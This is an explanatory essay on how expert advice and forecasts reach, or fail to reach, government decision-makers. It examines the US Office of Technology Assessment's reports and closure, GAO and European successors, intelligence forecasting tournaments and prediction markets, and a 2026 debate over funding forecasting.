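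The difference between existing and new messages probably applies to decisions about technology as well. An agency that licenses pesticides every month already has forms, deadlines and staff who must consider each safety report, much as a tax office already has a yearly letter to reword. A parliament facing a technology for the first time has none of these, so even a convincing report might lead to nothing unless someone first creates a procedure for acting on it.

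## What technology assessment offices changed

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a staff of experts working for the US Congress, published about 750 reports and papers between 1974 and 1995, on subjects from wheelchairs to nuclear weapons. The decisions at stake were much bigger than whether to send taxpayers a reminder, but the evidence about them is weaker. Every member of Congress could read the reports, so there is no group of legislators without access to compare them with.

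### How the office produced a report

Most OTA studies began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, usually supported by the committee's senior member from the other party. OTA's governing board, which had three senators and three representatives from each party, then decided whether the study could go ahead. Kunkle argues that this tight control made OTA an information service for Congress, although Daddario had originally wanted it to give early warning of harm that new technologies might do.

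The Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*, a collection of documents issued after the office closed, describes the rest of the process. The staff recruited an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject, who met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. The staff did most of the research and writing. Up to a hundred outsiders reviewed the draft, and the board checked that the staff had followed the process before allowing publication. A typical study took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, excluding overheads.

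The reports set out several policies and their likely consequences but seldom recommended one, which made OTA an "honest broker" in Pielke's sense. Peter Blair, then an assistant director, told a conference in 1994 that OTA did not ask its panels to agree, because Congress would probably not have wanted a study if agreement had been possible. Blair recalled a board member who voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its options. The member could accept that the staff had done the work properly and still oppose policies that would hurt his voters.

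OTA had not always kept politicians at this distance. *Science and Congress*, Adam Keiper's history of the office in The New Atlantis, recounts that board members at first placed their own aides on its staff. In 1977 the first director, Daddario, resigned. A Republican board member also quit, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had turned the board into a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to take over the office, and Daddario denied being forced out. The next director, Russell Peterson, took control of hiring despite a senator's threat to halve the budget. Peterson recalled replying that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation.

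Even a credible report could inform Congress only if someone there read it. OTA's main reports were as long as books, so it also published short summaries and sent members a one-page version. One representative asked if the page could be double-spaced, and a senator wanted it on an index card. Most congressional staff surveyed said the reports were useful, but nobody knows how many of the reports anyone in Congress read.

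### Lie detectors, computers, cholesterol and missiles

OTA's supporters say it changed laws and saved far more than it cost. The evidence for these claims varies widely from report to report.

In 1983 a congressional committee asked OTA whether polygraphs work. OTA reviewed the existing research and found that polygraphs did better than chance in criminal investigations, though with considerable error rates. It found no scientific support for using them to screen employees for security. In 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs, "in no small part" because of OTA's findings, according to The New Atlantis.

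This link is plausible because the finding was specific and the law went in the same direction. But the law came five years after the request, and legislators may also have objected to lie detectors because they are intrusive. Congress also exempted government employers, even though security screening was the use for which OTA had found no scientific support. A sceptic could argue that Congress followed the evidence only where the government did not have to change its own practices.

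The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, planned to spend more than $1 billion over five years on new computers and networks. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, had already pointed out problems with the plan when OTA reviewed it in *The Social Security Administration's Decentralized Computer Strategy* (1994). OTA supported the purchase but found that the agency had not thought enough about how the computers would improve its service. The New Atlantis reports that Congress used OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars.

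Some of that saving may only have been a delay. Four years later the auditor described what appears to be the same project in *Technical and Performance Challenges Threaten Progress of Modernization* (1998), and put the cost of a seven-year first phase at about $1 billion. An agency that spreads $1 billion evenly over seven years instead of five spends about $714 million in the first five years, which looks like a saving of $286 million, but it spends the rest later. The claimed saving may not have arisen this way, but anyone crediting OTA with it would have to rule this out. A delay could have been worthwhile if the agency had used the time to plan better, although the title of the 1998 report suggests the project was still in trouble.

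In 1989 Congress considered paying for cholesterol tests for elderly Americans through Medicare, their public health insurance. Clyde Behney, who ran OTA's health division, recalled that health organisations, members of Congress and elderly people all wanted the tests. OTA put the cost at $5 billion and could not show that the tests would make elderly people healthier. Congress turned the proposal down.

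If Behney's account is right, unwelcome evidence persuaded legislators to give up something popular. But Behney had an interest in saying so, and legislators could have refused because of the $5 billion cost even if they expected the tests to work. Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubted that OTA deserved the credit for such savings, since other people had held the same opinions.

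Missile defence divided the parties much more sharply. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles. The following year OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who judged that the shield was so unlikely to work as advertised that the prospect should not guide national policy. A fuller and more cautious report followed in 1985. In 1988 another report concluded that the system could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles.

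According to The New Atlantis, the last report gave Democrats in Congress arguments for scaling back the programme. Weiss described this kind of use, in which research supports a position people already hold. The report could still have made a difference if it persuaded undecided members. But many of the plan's supporters changed their opinion of OTA rather than of missile defence. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that the office had long ago lost its pretence of objectivity.

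In the first three cases, legislators who followed the evidence could save money or regulate others. Only missile defence required them to oppose their party's leader, and the evidence seems to have persuaded few of them to do so. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, particularly when OTA's admirers chose most of them, but the results are roughly what the sceptics would predict.

OTA's reports sometimes persuaded Congress to drop a bill or do nothing, and a list of laws would not show that influence. Amo Houghton, a Republican who chaired the board, said that one study of climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation, but he did not say how many votes it had changed. He also pointed out that OTA's 1975 report on oil tanker safety was useful enough to reissue in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The report may have remained useful because it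 was far-sighted or because Congress had left the problem unsolved.

### The price of neutrality

The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA stayed neutral to survive in Congress, where power is divided. The office worked for both parties and for dozens of committees with conflicting aims, so a firm recommendation would have pleased some of them and given others a reason to cut its budget. On this argument, the same experts might have behaved differently in the White House, because an advisor with a single boss has more to gain from loyalty.

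Carter's paper on missile defence supports Bimber's argument. It gave one physicist's verdict, without the usual panel or a range of options, and Republicans still resented it a decade later. Ordinary OTA reports on equally technical subjects rarely caused such resentment.

Neutrality also limited OTA's influence. A leading congressman complained to the *New York Times* that Congress needed "clear strategic advice" but got a list of options. Legislators could simply choose the option they already preferred. OTA's staff were proud when both sides of a debate cited their work, as happened with the North American Free Trade Agreement, but Sarewitz describes the same pattern, in which opposing sides each use research to support their position.

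Bimber himself wrote, in a passage quoted by The New Atlantis, that OTA "did not swing votes or change public opinion in a visible way". He thought it mostly helped committees frame issues in fairly obscure fields. That help can still be valuable. In the licensing example, the suggestion of a one-year regional trial was more useful to the ministry than a report that was right 80% of the time. But legislators are unlikely to remember who first suggested an option, so an office that works this way gets little credit.

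Bimber has to explain why Congress abolished OTA despite its neutrality. Neutrality may have protected the office from powerful opponents for years without winning it many committed supporters. That would be enough in normal times, but not when congressional leaders were looking for something to cut.

### Slow, redundant and biased?

Supporters and critics of OTA complained most often that it was too slow. A Congress lasts two years, so a report requested on the first day would arrive in the last six months, and one requested much later would arrive after the next election. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House science committee in 1995, said that OTA had no feel for the "legislative rhythm".

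Julie Gorte, a former staff member, replied that OTA worked on "termites in the basement" problems, which develop slowly, rather than on immediate threats. Many of its subjects came before Congress repeatedly, so a report that came too late for one bill could still be ready for the next. The polygraph report, for example, was ready years before Congress passed a law on the subject. Staff also testified and briefed committees while a study was under way. The National Academies, which some critics suggested as a replacement, often took longer. In its early years, OTA had faced the opposite complaint, that it focused on short studies and neglected long-term dangers.

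Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that wrote the bill ending OTA's funding, agreed that OTA had "done a good job" but said that other congressional agencies did the same work. The licensing example shows how little a second report can add. One report that is right 80% of the time is worth 34 to the ministry. A second report that is equally accurate and independent of the first would add only 1.6, because it changes the decision only when the first verdict was "harmful" and the second is "safe".

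The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) shared subjects with other agencies more than it duplicated their work, because they seldom asked the same questions. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions very quickly, and one employee said that anything taking about two weeks there used to count as a "major project". When the House considered moving OTA's work to that service, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that their methods were too different and that a merger would substantially harm the service.

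Former staff told The New Atlantis that 80 to 90% of OTA's employees were Democrats. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) details the accusations of bias. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit missile defence. Three analysts whom the director, Jack Gibbons, had asked to review Carter's paper advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that the three were themselves unsympathetic to missile defence. By then it would have been hard to find a qualified reviewer whom both sides trusted.

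OTA's defenders said it had only reported what the technology could do. Democrats disliked some of its reports too, especially those on deregulation. Richard Sclove's criticism, in a report for the Woodrow Wilson Center, would have applied even if the staff had been more politically balanced. He argued that every assessment depends on value judgements about what to study and how to frame it, and that OTA's reputation for objectivity helped to hide those judgements.

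### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut what Congress spent on itself. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, a tiny part of the federal budget. According to OTA's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), the new leaders made the office a symbol of their ability to shrink the government. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

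Board members from both parties tried to save OTA. They included Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator whose attacks had led Peterson to resign as director in 1979. Few other legislators had much to do with OTA, because it worked mainly for committee chairs, and the many new members of Congress hardly knew it existed.

Cash and colleagues would expect this, because the people who had helped choose and oversee the studies trusted them, while the others had no such reason to. But board members also had some control over OTA's work, and people tend to defend what they control. Either way, the quality of the reports did little to protect the office, since even Packard had praised its work.

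### Congress without the office

Comparing the laws Congress passed before and after OTA closed in 1995 cannot easily show whether OTA's advice improved them, because the election that led to the closure also changed which party ran Congress and what it wanted to achieve. The new majority also cut committee staff. Figures cited by the Congressional Research Service show that committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and that the number of hearings fell by 63% between the Congresses elected in 1978 and 2014.

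Some of OTA's work outlasted the office. About 50 former employees found jobs at the National Academies, and after someone mailed anthrax to Congress in 2001, members searched for OTA's old reports on weapons of mass destruction. For a few years, Congress still had some of what the office had provided, and by the time the reports were outdated, much else had changed.

OTA had many studies in progress when Congress decided to abolish it. The staff finished some, shortened others and dropped the rest, including most of a large study of fish farming. A researcher might get a fairer comparison by asking whether Congress later handled the subjects of the finished studies better than those of the abandoned ones, since the same Congress would have dealt with both. But the staff may have finished the easiest or most wanted studies first, and someone would still have to judge the quality of the laws.

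In July 2006 the House science committee held a hearing on whether Congress had enough advice. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, was a Republican who had supported OTA. According to the American Institute of Physics report *Is Congress Getting the S&T Analysis It Needs?* (2006), he said that in many cases Congress had sound analysis but lacked the political will to act on it.

Boehlert's remark carries some weight because he wanted Congress to have more advice and still thought that a lack of advice was often not the problem. But it is an experienced politician's impression, and he did not say how to tell a legislator who lacks will from one who disagrees. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, said at the same hearing that members had plenty of information but could not judge which of it was valid. He and Boehlert could both be right about different bills. Vernon Ehlers,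 another physicist in Congress, said that Congress had managed without OTA "not particularly well, but not particularly badly either".

### Giving the job to an auditor

Congress tried technology assessment again in 2001, when it told the General Accounting Office to conduct one with a budget of up to $500,000. The office, renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, studied using biometrics, such as fingerprints, for border control. The New Atlantis called the result impressive, but an outside review found it only minimally useful to Congress, perhaps because GAO had little experience of analysing policy options.

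GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than the 20 to 30 reports OTA used to publish a year. In 2019, with Congress's encouragement, GAO opened a larger science and technology unit with 49 staff and plans for up to 140, although part of their work is auditing government science programmes.

GAO usually measures its success by the money its work saves and the share of its recommendations that agencies adopt. These measures suit audits because the results are easy to check. If GAO tells an agency to stop paying a supplier twice, anyone can check whether it has stopped and how much it saved. But an assessment that only offers options contains no recommendations to adopt. Counting adopted recommendations could also encourage an office to recommend changes that agencies already find easy.

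Members of Congress who praised GAO's technical work in 2017 mentioned its testimony, its reviews of draft bills and the recommendations that agencies had adopted. These examples show that advice reached legislators and that agencies acted on recommendations, but not that decisions improved.

In 2018 Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to study its needs. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and also creating an office to help Congress absorb the advice it already received, partly by helping committees recruit science advisors. The US cities that dropped their own successful messages had a similar problem using information they already had.

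Attempts to revive OTA have repeatedly failed. Congress left the 1972 Act in force, so the office needs only money and a new board to reopen. In 2001 Holt found 87 co-sponsors for a bill to fund it, almost all of them Democrats. In 2004 the House rejected a proposal to spend $30 million on a similar centre inside GAO. In 2019 the House voted to give OTA $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. The academy did not consider reviving OTA because, as one member of its panel explained, Congress had chosen not to do so for 25 years. Without support from both parties, a revived office would start with the reputation for bias that damaged the original.

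### European offices and kinds of impact

According to Houghton, by 1995 parliaments or governments in Austria, Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had copied or adapted OTA, as had the European Community. Their offices work in different ways. In France, members of parliament lead the studies. Germany's parliament hires a research institute to run its office, and Britain's parliamentary office is best known for briefings of about four pages.

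Each arrangement addresses one of the complaints about OTA but may make another worse. French legislators almost certainly know about a study they have led, but outsiders may suspect them of shaping its findings. A four-page briefing is more likely to arrive in time and be read, but has less room to compare options. An outside institute is harder for politicians to control, but its staff may know less about what politicians need.

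European researchers have defined impact to include more than changes in the law. They distinguish three kinds: raising knowledge, forming attitudes and starting action. An assessment raises knowledge if legislators come to understand a technology or its consequences better. It forms attitudes if they come to see the issue differently, for example by treating an engineering problem as a question about privacy. It starts action if they hold a hearing, commission more work, or pass or drop a bill. The following table applies this typology to OTA and suggests what evidence would be needed to show each kind of impact.

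| Kind of impact | Possible example from OTA | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising knowledge | Legislators learn how often polygraphs are wrong | They answer factual questions better than similar legislators who have not seen the report |
| Forming attitudes | Legislators ask what new Social Security computers are for, and not only what they cost | Their questions and stated priorities change after the report, and not just because the news has changed |
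| Starting action | Congress refuses to pay for cholesterol tests | Legislators vote differently from the intentions they recorded beforehand |

Under the typology, an office like OTA gets credit for work that a count of new laws would miss. The typology also makes success easier to claim, because almost any report teaches somebody something. An office could raise knowledge every year without changing any decisions. A report can also have any of the three kinds of effect even if it is wrong.

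Asking legislators whether they found a report useful, as the surveys of congressional staff did, doesn't distinguish between these effects. A legislator might call a report useful just because it gave her a good quotation for a speech she was going to make anyway. An office would learn more by recording which option committee members favour before and after they read a report. This would cost little compared with a two-year study, although politicians may be reluctant to record an opinion they might later have to abandon.

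## Whether accurate forecasts reach the people who decide

Assessment offices seldom find out how accurate their reports were, because most reports set out options and make few predictions that anyone could check. Forecasters who give probabilities do find out, and their record gives governments a way to tell good forecasts from bad. By about 2015 the US intelligence agencies had paid for a great many forecasts and knew how accurate they were, but hardly used them. This suggests that being unable to tell good information from bad is not the main reason governments neglect it.

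### How to win a forecasting tournament

IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence, ran the agencies' contests of 2011 to 2015. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, it held four tournaments over four years and supported five university teams to find the best ways of collecting and combining the beliefs of a crowd. Each team tried to submit the most accurate probabilities it could every day (*Developing expert political judgment*, 2016). The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won with forecasts from members of the public.

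The project trained its forecasters to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. A forecaster asked whether a president will lose power this year would first work out how often presidents in similar countries lose power, then consider the latest news. The project also put some forecasters into teams that shared information and argued about their reasons.

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. Participants tended to be more accurate if they had training, worked in teams, or were more intelligent, politically knowledgeable or open-minded. The most accurate participants tended to stay ahead over time, which would not happen if they had merely been lucky. The project could therefore put the top 2% into elite teams after the first year and call them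 superforecasters.

Finally, the project combined the forecasts. It gave more weight to people with better records, then moved the average farther from 50%. In an example from Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, an average of 80% became 95%, and an average of 30% became 15%.

This adjustment makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at even odds on an event, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that raises the odds to 4 to 1. Each forecasts 80%, so the average is also 80%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. The average is too cautious because neither forecaster knows what the other has found. If both had found the same evidence, 80% would have been right and the adjustment would have made the forecast overconfident. How far to adjust the average therefore depends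 on how much the forecasters' knowledge overlaps. Tetlock and colleagues list the fine-tuning of these formulas among the reasons the project won.

Arc Digital reports that the project outperformed the other research teams by a third or more. This doesn't show how the project's forecasts compared with the reports that intelligence analysts write as part of their jobs.

### The market against the reports

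In 2010 the intelligence agencies started their own prediction market on a classified network. To avoid conflicts of interest, staff traded with points rather than money on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date.

In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared this market's forecasts with those in 41 intelligence reports, each the agreed view of analysts from several agencies. The reports contained few numbers and many statements like "we cannot rule out" that one group would confront another's militia. Stastny and Lehner turned 99 such statements into questions and posted them on the market. They also asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probability that the reports implied for each question. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points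 away from what happened, and the analysts' estimates of what the reports implied were 42 points away.

The market had newer information, since at least 13 days passed between a report's publication and the question's appearance on the market. If that explained the market's lead, the lead should have been largest where the gap was longest, but it was smallest there. The market also stayed ahead when the readers took recent events into account.

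The readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions for which at least two readers gave a probability, their answers differed by 50 percentage points or more, so one reader could think a report predicted war while another thought it predicted peace.

Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, thought the comparison unfair to the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, points out that the readers had to give their own forecast just before saying what the report implied, and suspects that they could not put the first number out of their minds. The two sets of answers were strongly correlated. Mandel also calculated Brier scores for the forecasts that the readers made on their own account:

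| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading the report | 0.150 |

Five analysts working alone did about as well as the crowd. After reading the reports, they may have done slightly better, though the difference could be chance. If the reports were so inaccurate, it is odd that reading them did not make the analysts less accurate.

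The original researchers replied that a correlation proves little, since two people who forecast the temperature in Toronto for each month of the year will agree closely just because both know that July is warmer than January. A fairer test is whether a reader's interpretation of a report matched her own forecast more closely than it matched other readers' forecasts. It did, but only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.43 with her own forecast and 0.26 with the others. The researchers also said that a report has no true probability hidden inside it, so it makes sense to score what readers take from it. This second reply is a good one for anyone interested in decisions, because a minister can only act on what she thinks the report says.

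The market's victory is also less impressive because giving the same low forecast for every question would have done about as well or better. Stastny and Lehner's counts imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Answering 18% to every question would have given a Brier score of roughly 0.15, and answering 0% would have given about 0.18, much the same as the market's score. Nobody knew beforehand how few of the events would happen, and Stastny and Lehner thought the questions unusually hard. But the market, like the reports, tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. Of the 15 events it put at around 70%, four occurred.

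Ordinary analysts can do much better than this. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, while giving every event the same probability, even the best one, would have scored 0.24. Their main fault was too much caution, such as saying 75% when they could have said 90%, and they were more cautious on subjects that mattered more to policy. When Mandel and Barnes moved the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, much as the Good Judgment Project did with its averages, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from about 13 percentage points to 4.

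The Canadian analysts chose what to forecast, and a forecast such as "it is very unlikely that either country will launch a war in the next six months" is fairly safe in most years. Mandel and Barnes also had to leave out many forecasts that were too vague to score, although the results stayed good when they counted these as coin tosses. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study of 3,622 forecasts, found the same accuracy and underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics were the main explanation for the results.

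So it is uncertain how much a crowd adds to a good analyst, and an agency that declined to rebuild its work around a crowd was not obviously foolish. The Canadian unit's treatment of its own numbers is harder to defend. Its analysts wrote probabilities such as 9 out of 10 into internal drafts, but the unit left them out of the finished reports it sent to the rest of the government.

### A market that nobody owned

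Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the classified market over its lifetime. One insider guessed that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market, which would be at most two a year.

The market lost its funding in 2020, though the agencies had not decided it was useless. IARPA had built it as an experiment and needed another office to take it over. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, did so but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders then concluded that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. The Good Judgment Project's methods fared no better. Its training course circulated among analysts, but nobody whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt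 to include forecasts from polls like the project's in a report.

Citations may slightly understate the market's influence. An analyst could look at the price and reconsider a draft without ever mentioning the market, and one interviewee said the rules for documenting sources made it awkward to cite. But if hundreds of analysts had relied on the market, someone would presumably have fought to keep it.

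Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence, from regional analysts to a national security advisor. They asked how new forecasting programmes could outlive the research stage, and sorted the answers under five obstacles taken from earlier research. Most interviewees mentioned more than one obstacle.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | What some of them said |
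|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office has the job of running such tools, and analysts fear a record of their mistakes |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Policymakers find probabilities "wonky" or irrelevant to their choices |
| Doubts about efficacy | 48% | Few people know how accurate the forecasts have been |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to try a new platform |
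| Lack of transparency | 8% | People discount a method they can't follow |

The third row is what we would expect if lack of knowledge were the main obstacle. One analyst admitted having thought that the people on the platform were bored and "did not have an actual job". Better publicity might have changed that analyst's mind. But about half the interviewees did not mention efficacy, and several who did also described problems that publicity would not solve.

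The first row is harder to interpret because it combines two complaints with different remedies. Some interviewees said that nobody was in charge. One said, "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." The same obstacle stopped US cities from keeping their own successful messages, and a government can remove it by giving somebody the job and a budget. Other interviewees said that the market threatened people because it gave a junior analyst's opinion the same weight as a senior one's and kept a record of who had been wrong. Setting up an office with a budget would not make middle managers object to that any less. According to Arc Digital, Tetlock suspects that the agencies gave up tournaments because they exposed the inaccuracy of experienced professionals. He may be right, but he has a stake in the question because the agencies passed over his methods.

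One interviewee explained the lack of interest by saying that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is sometimes true, but in the licensing example the ministry should refuse a licence once the chance of harm passes one in three, so 20% and 40% call for opposite decisions. The difference matters when the threshold lies between the two figures, and officials who have never worked out their threshold can't know whether it does. They may have no use for the forecast as things stand because they have no threshold to compare it with, even where the difference should change their decision.

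Another interviewee complained that enthusiasts had concentrated on "asking things that can be measured". *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for a new US programme, makes the same criticism of the IARPA tournaments. IARPA wanted to know how accurate crowds could be, so it needed many questions that would soon have clear answers, and it accepted questions that were less relevant to policy to get them. That was reasonable in an experiment on accuracy, but it meant that the agencies' excellent evidence of forecasters' ability came from questions that few policymakers had asked.

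Many interviewees thought that a single powerful supporter would solve most of this problem. One said that if the president's daily intelligence briefing included a crowd forecast, other offices would want theirs included too. Sixty per cent favoured requiring analysts to mention any relevant crowd forecast and explain why if they disagreed with it. Opponents predicted that analysts would do the minimum to comply and resent the requirement. Analysts would certainly cite more forecasts if they had to, but they might not think about them.

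Samotin and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Their interviewees all knew about the platforms, many through earlier contact with forecasting projects, and may not resemble other intelligence staff. Starting from five fixed explanations could have led the researchers to miss another. The answers show what people believe caused the market to fail, which may not be the actual cause. With 25 interviews, the differences between the top three obstacles could easily be due to chance. Friedman and Horowitz had also published research with Mellers and Tetlock, and Samotin and colleagues assume that the agencies should have made more use of the forecasts. A more skeptical researcher might have asked whether analysts looked at the market and reasonably decided that it added little to what they already knew.

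The low figure for transparency may also be misleading, because people who had hardly ever seen a crowd forecast in a report had little occasion to complain that it was opaque. When the researchers asked what should accompany such a forecast, most people wanted to know how the method worked, and others wanted to know who was in the crowd and what evidence they had used. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which the market did not systematically collect.

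### Forecasts that officials asked for

If forecasts went unused because the questions were irrelevant and no one was responsible for the forecasts, they should be used more when officials choose the questions or a government office runs the platform. There have been at least three such attempts.

In the State Department's forecasting trial on coca spraying in Colombia, the narcotics bureau helped choose the question, but the forecasts only confirmed the bureau's existing plan. CNAS concluded that forecasts have the most effect when they contradict the consensus inside an office.

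The bureau had also protected itself before the forecasts arrived by selling some of its spraying aircraft and arranging to give the rest to the Colombian police, who could start spraying again if their government changed its mind. A wrong guess would therefore do the bureau less harm, which made an accurate forecast less useful. CNAS also noticed an obstacle in how the department was organized. Its planners sat in a central staff that wrote long-term strategies, while the office that had to decide what to do with the aircraft had no planning staff of its own to pose forecasting questions or use the answers.

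In a second, much broader attempt, the Prague think tank Czech Priorities ran a tournament with the forecasting platform Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023. Sixteen ministries, departments and other public bodies chose topics useful to them and worked out the wording of the questions in workshops. The tournament had 54 questions, with an average of 72 forecasters each, and produced 16 reports that gave officials the reasoning as well as the probabilities. This was close to what the American interviewees had said they wanted.

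A handful of the public bodies acted on the forecasts they received. One case concerned the redesign of debt relief in the Czech Republic, where about 6% of the population have debts in arrears and lobbyists were pressing hard. In another, Slovakia's finance ministry had asked how likely some extreme economic scenarios were, to check its own estimates. Other partners said they had used the forecasts in making policy, but the organisers had seen no evidence of it.

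Debt relief is the more interesting of the two cases because it was contested and the forecasts apparently still had some influence. But "acted on" is the organisers' own description, and it could mean anything from rewriting a law to raising a point in a meeting. They don't say what the officials would have done without the forecasts, or whether the result was any better. The finance ministry's request is easier to interpret, because the ministry had its own estimates and wanted a second opinion on them.

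The organisers also found that officials, left to themselves, would have asked almost entirely long-term questions. Forecasters can't build a record until the questions have answers, and a tournament that rewards accuracy needs those answers within months. So the organisers had to steer their partners towards shorter-term questions, which officials had more reason to act on at once but which were not always what they had come to ask. Cash and colleagues' point that improving one quality of advice can damage another applies here. If a ministry is making a 20-year decision about a technology, nobody can show in time that the forecasts it most wants are accurate.

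Britain's government took the third approach and ran its own platform. In April 2020 it started Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament meant to improve its intelligence analysis. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, on subjects from Taiwan to Arctic sea ice. About 200 of them took part regularly in any month. Forecasters could use only public information.

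Unlike the American market, Cosmic Bazaar had an obvious owner, the official in charge of standards for intelligence assessment across the British government. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters. That month INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme for policymakers, announced that the two platforms would ask their forecasters the same questions about biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet, and compare the answers. INFER said both platforms had already had a positive impact on decisions, but gave no example. Britain has not published Cosmic Bazaar's results, Arc Digital noted, so outsiders can't judge its accuracy, let alone its influence.

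It is also unclear what happened to Cosmic Bazaar. A former Treasury official who now runs a forecasting organisation wrote in 2026 that Britain had closed its internal forecasting market, but gave no date or reason. If the platform did close, it did so despite having an official owner and 2,000 forecasters. In an August 2024 notice, the Cabinet Office (2024) sought a company to supply and manage a crowd forecasting platform for "high priority questions". The government evidently still wanted crowd forecasts then, and may have meant to replace Cosmic Bazaar with a ready-made product. However, the notice only invited companies to register their interest, so it is not evidence that a replacement followed.

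These cases give some support to the view that forecasts need the right conditions. The Czech bodies that helped write their questions seem to have used the answers more in six months than American intelligence reports usually used the classified market in a year. But the Czech test was short, and the attentive think tank involved evaluated its own work. None of the cases shows an agency dropping a plan it was committed to because a forecast went against it.

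### The 2026 dispute over funding

By 2026 some forecasting enthusiasts were losing patience with the field. Much of its funding had come from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. In an essay that year, a forecaster who had once ranked first on the platform Manifold urged these donors to stop funding forecasting. The essay put their spending at close to $100 million and argued that this should have produced visible results by then. It said that animal campaigners could point to hundreds of millions of hens that no longer lived in cages, and malaria charities to lives saved, but that nobody could point to a better decision that came from a forecast.

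In the essay, the critic also suggested that donors had kept funding forecasting because clever people enjoy it as a game, and because correcting a probability from 57% to 53% feels like useful work. If forecasts were valuable, the critic thought, donors would mostly be hiring teams to answer important questions, but they had instead paid for one platform after another.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which he founded with Tetlock and others, replied that much of its influence was confidential. He said the institute had advised senior US national security officials and informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards, but could share few details publicly. It had shown some case studies to its funders. He thought it fairer to compare the institute with think tanks, whose effects are also diffuse and hard to trace. He agreed that its impact had so far fallen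 far short of his hopes.

He did give one example that outsiders can follow. The institute had held a tournament on threats to human survival, in which forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon do so well on most existing tests that the tests would stop being informative. The tournament also found that views about progress on these tests did not separate people who were very worried about AI from people who were not. A large charitable funder then invited proposals for better tests, cited the tournament, and told the institute that the tournament had played a part in the decision. The forecast answered a question the funder cared about and pointed to something it could do. But the funder was a charity already well disposed to forecasting, and its position was very different from that of a ministry that answers to voters and has to fight for its budget.

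Confidentiality is a fair reason for not publishing evidence of influence, since officials who take outside advice on national security will not want it publicised. The Office of Technology Assessment would also have failed the critic's standard, because hardly anyone could point to a vote it had changed. But an organisation with no influence could also cite confidentiality. Letting funders see the evidence helps, though they have already backed the work and may be inclined to judge it favourably. An independent evaluator with access to the confidential cases would be more convincing.

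Even that would leave out whether the influence is good. Another participant in the argument objected that the defenders treated all influence as good. Someone who thinks the institute's forecasters badly underrate the dangers of AI would not want companies to listen to them.

The former Treasury official who directs the Swift Centre, a British organisation that teaches forecasting to governments, made a different criticism. The director thinks forecasting is useful but that its supporters promote the wrong part of it. They spend weeks on the exact wording of a question and much less time on whether anybody needs the answer. Senior officials often don't know which risks to worry about, and would like help with that first. A bare percentage may also never reach a minister, because the officials who check the minister's papers are likely to send it back as too technical.

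On this account, small gains in accuracy hardly matter to the people who decide. The benefit comes from writing down probabilities, because two people in the same meeting who agree that something "could" happen may find that their estimates are 40 points apart.

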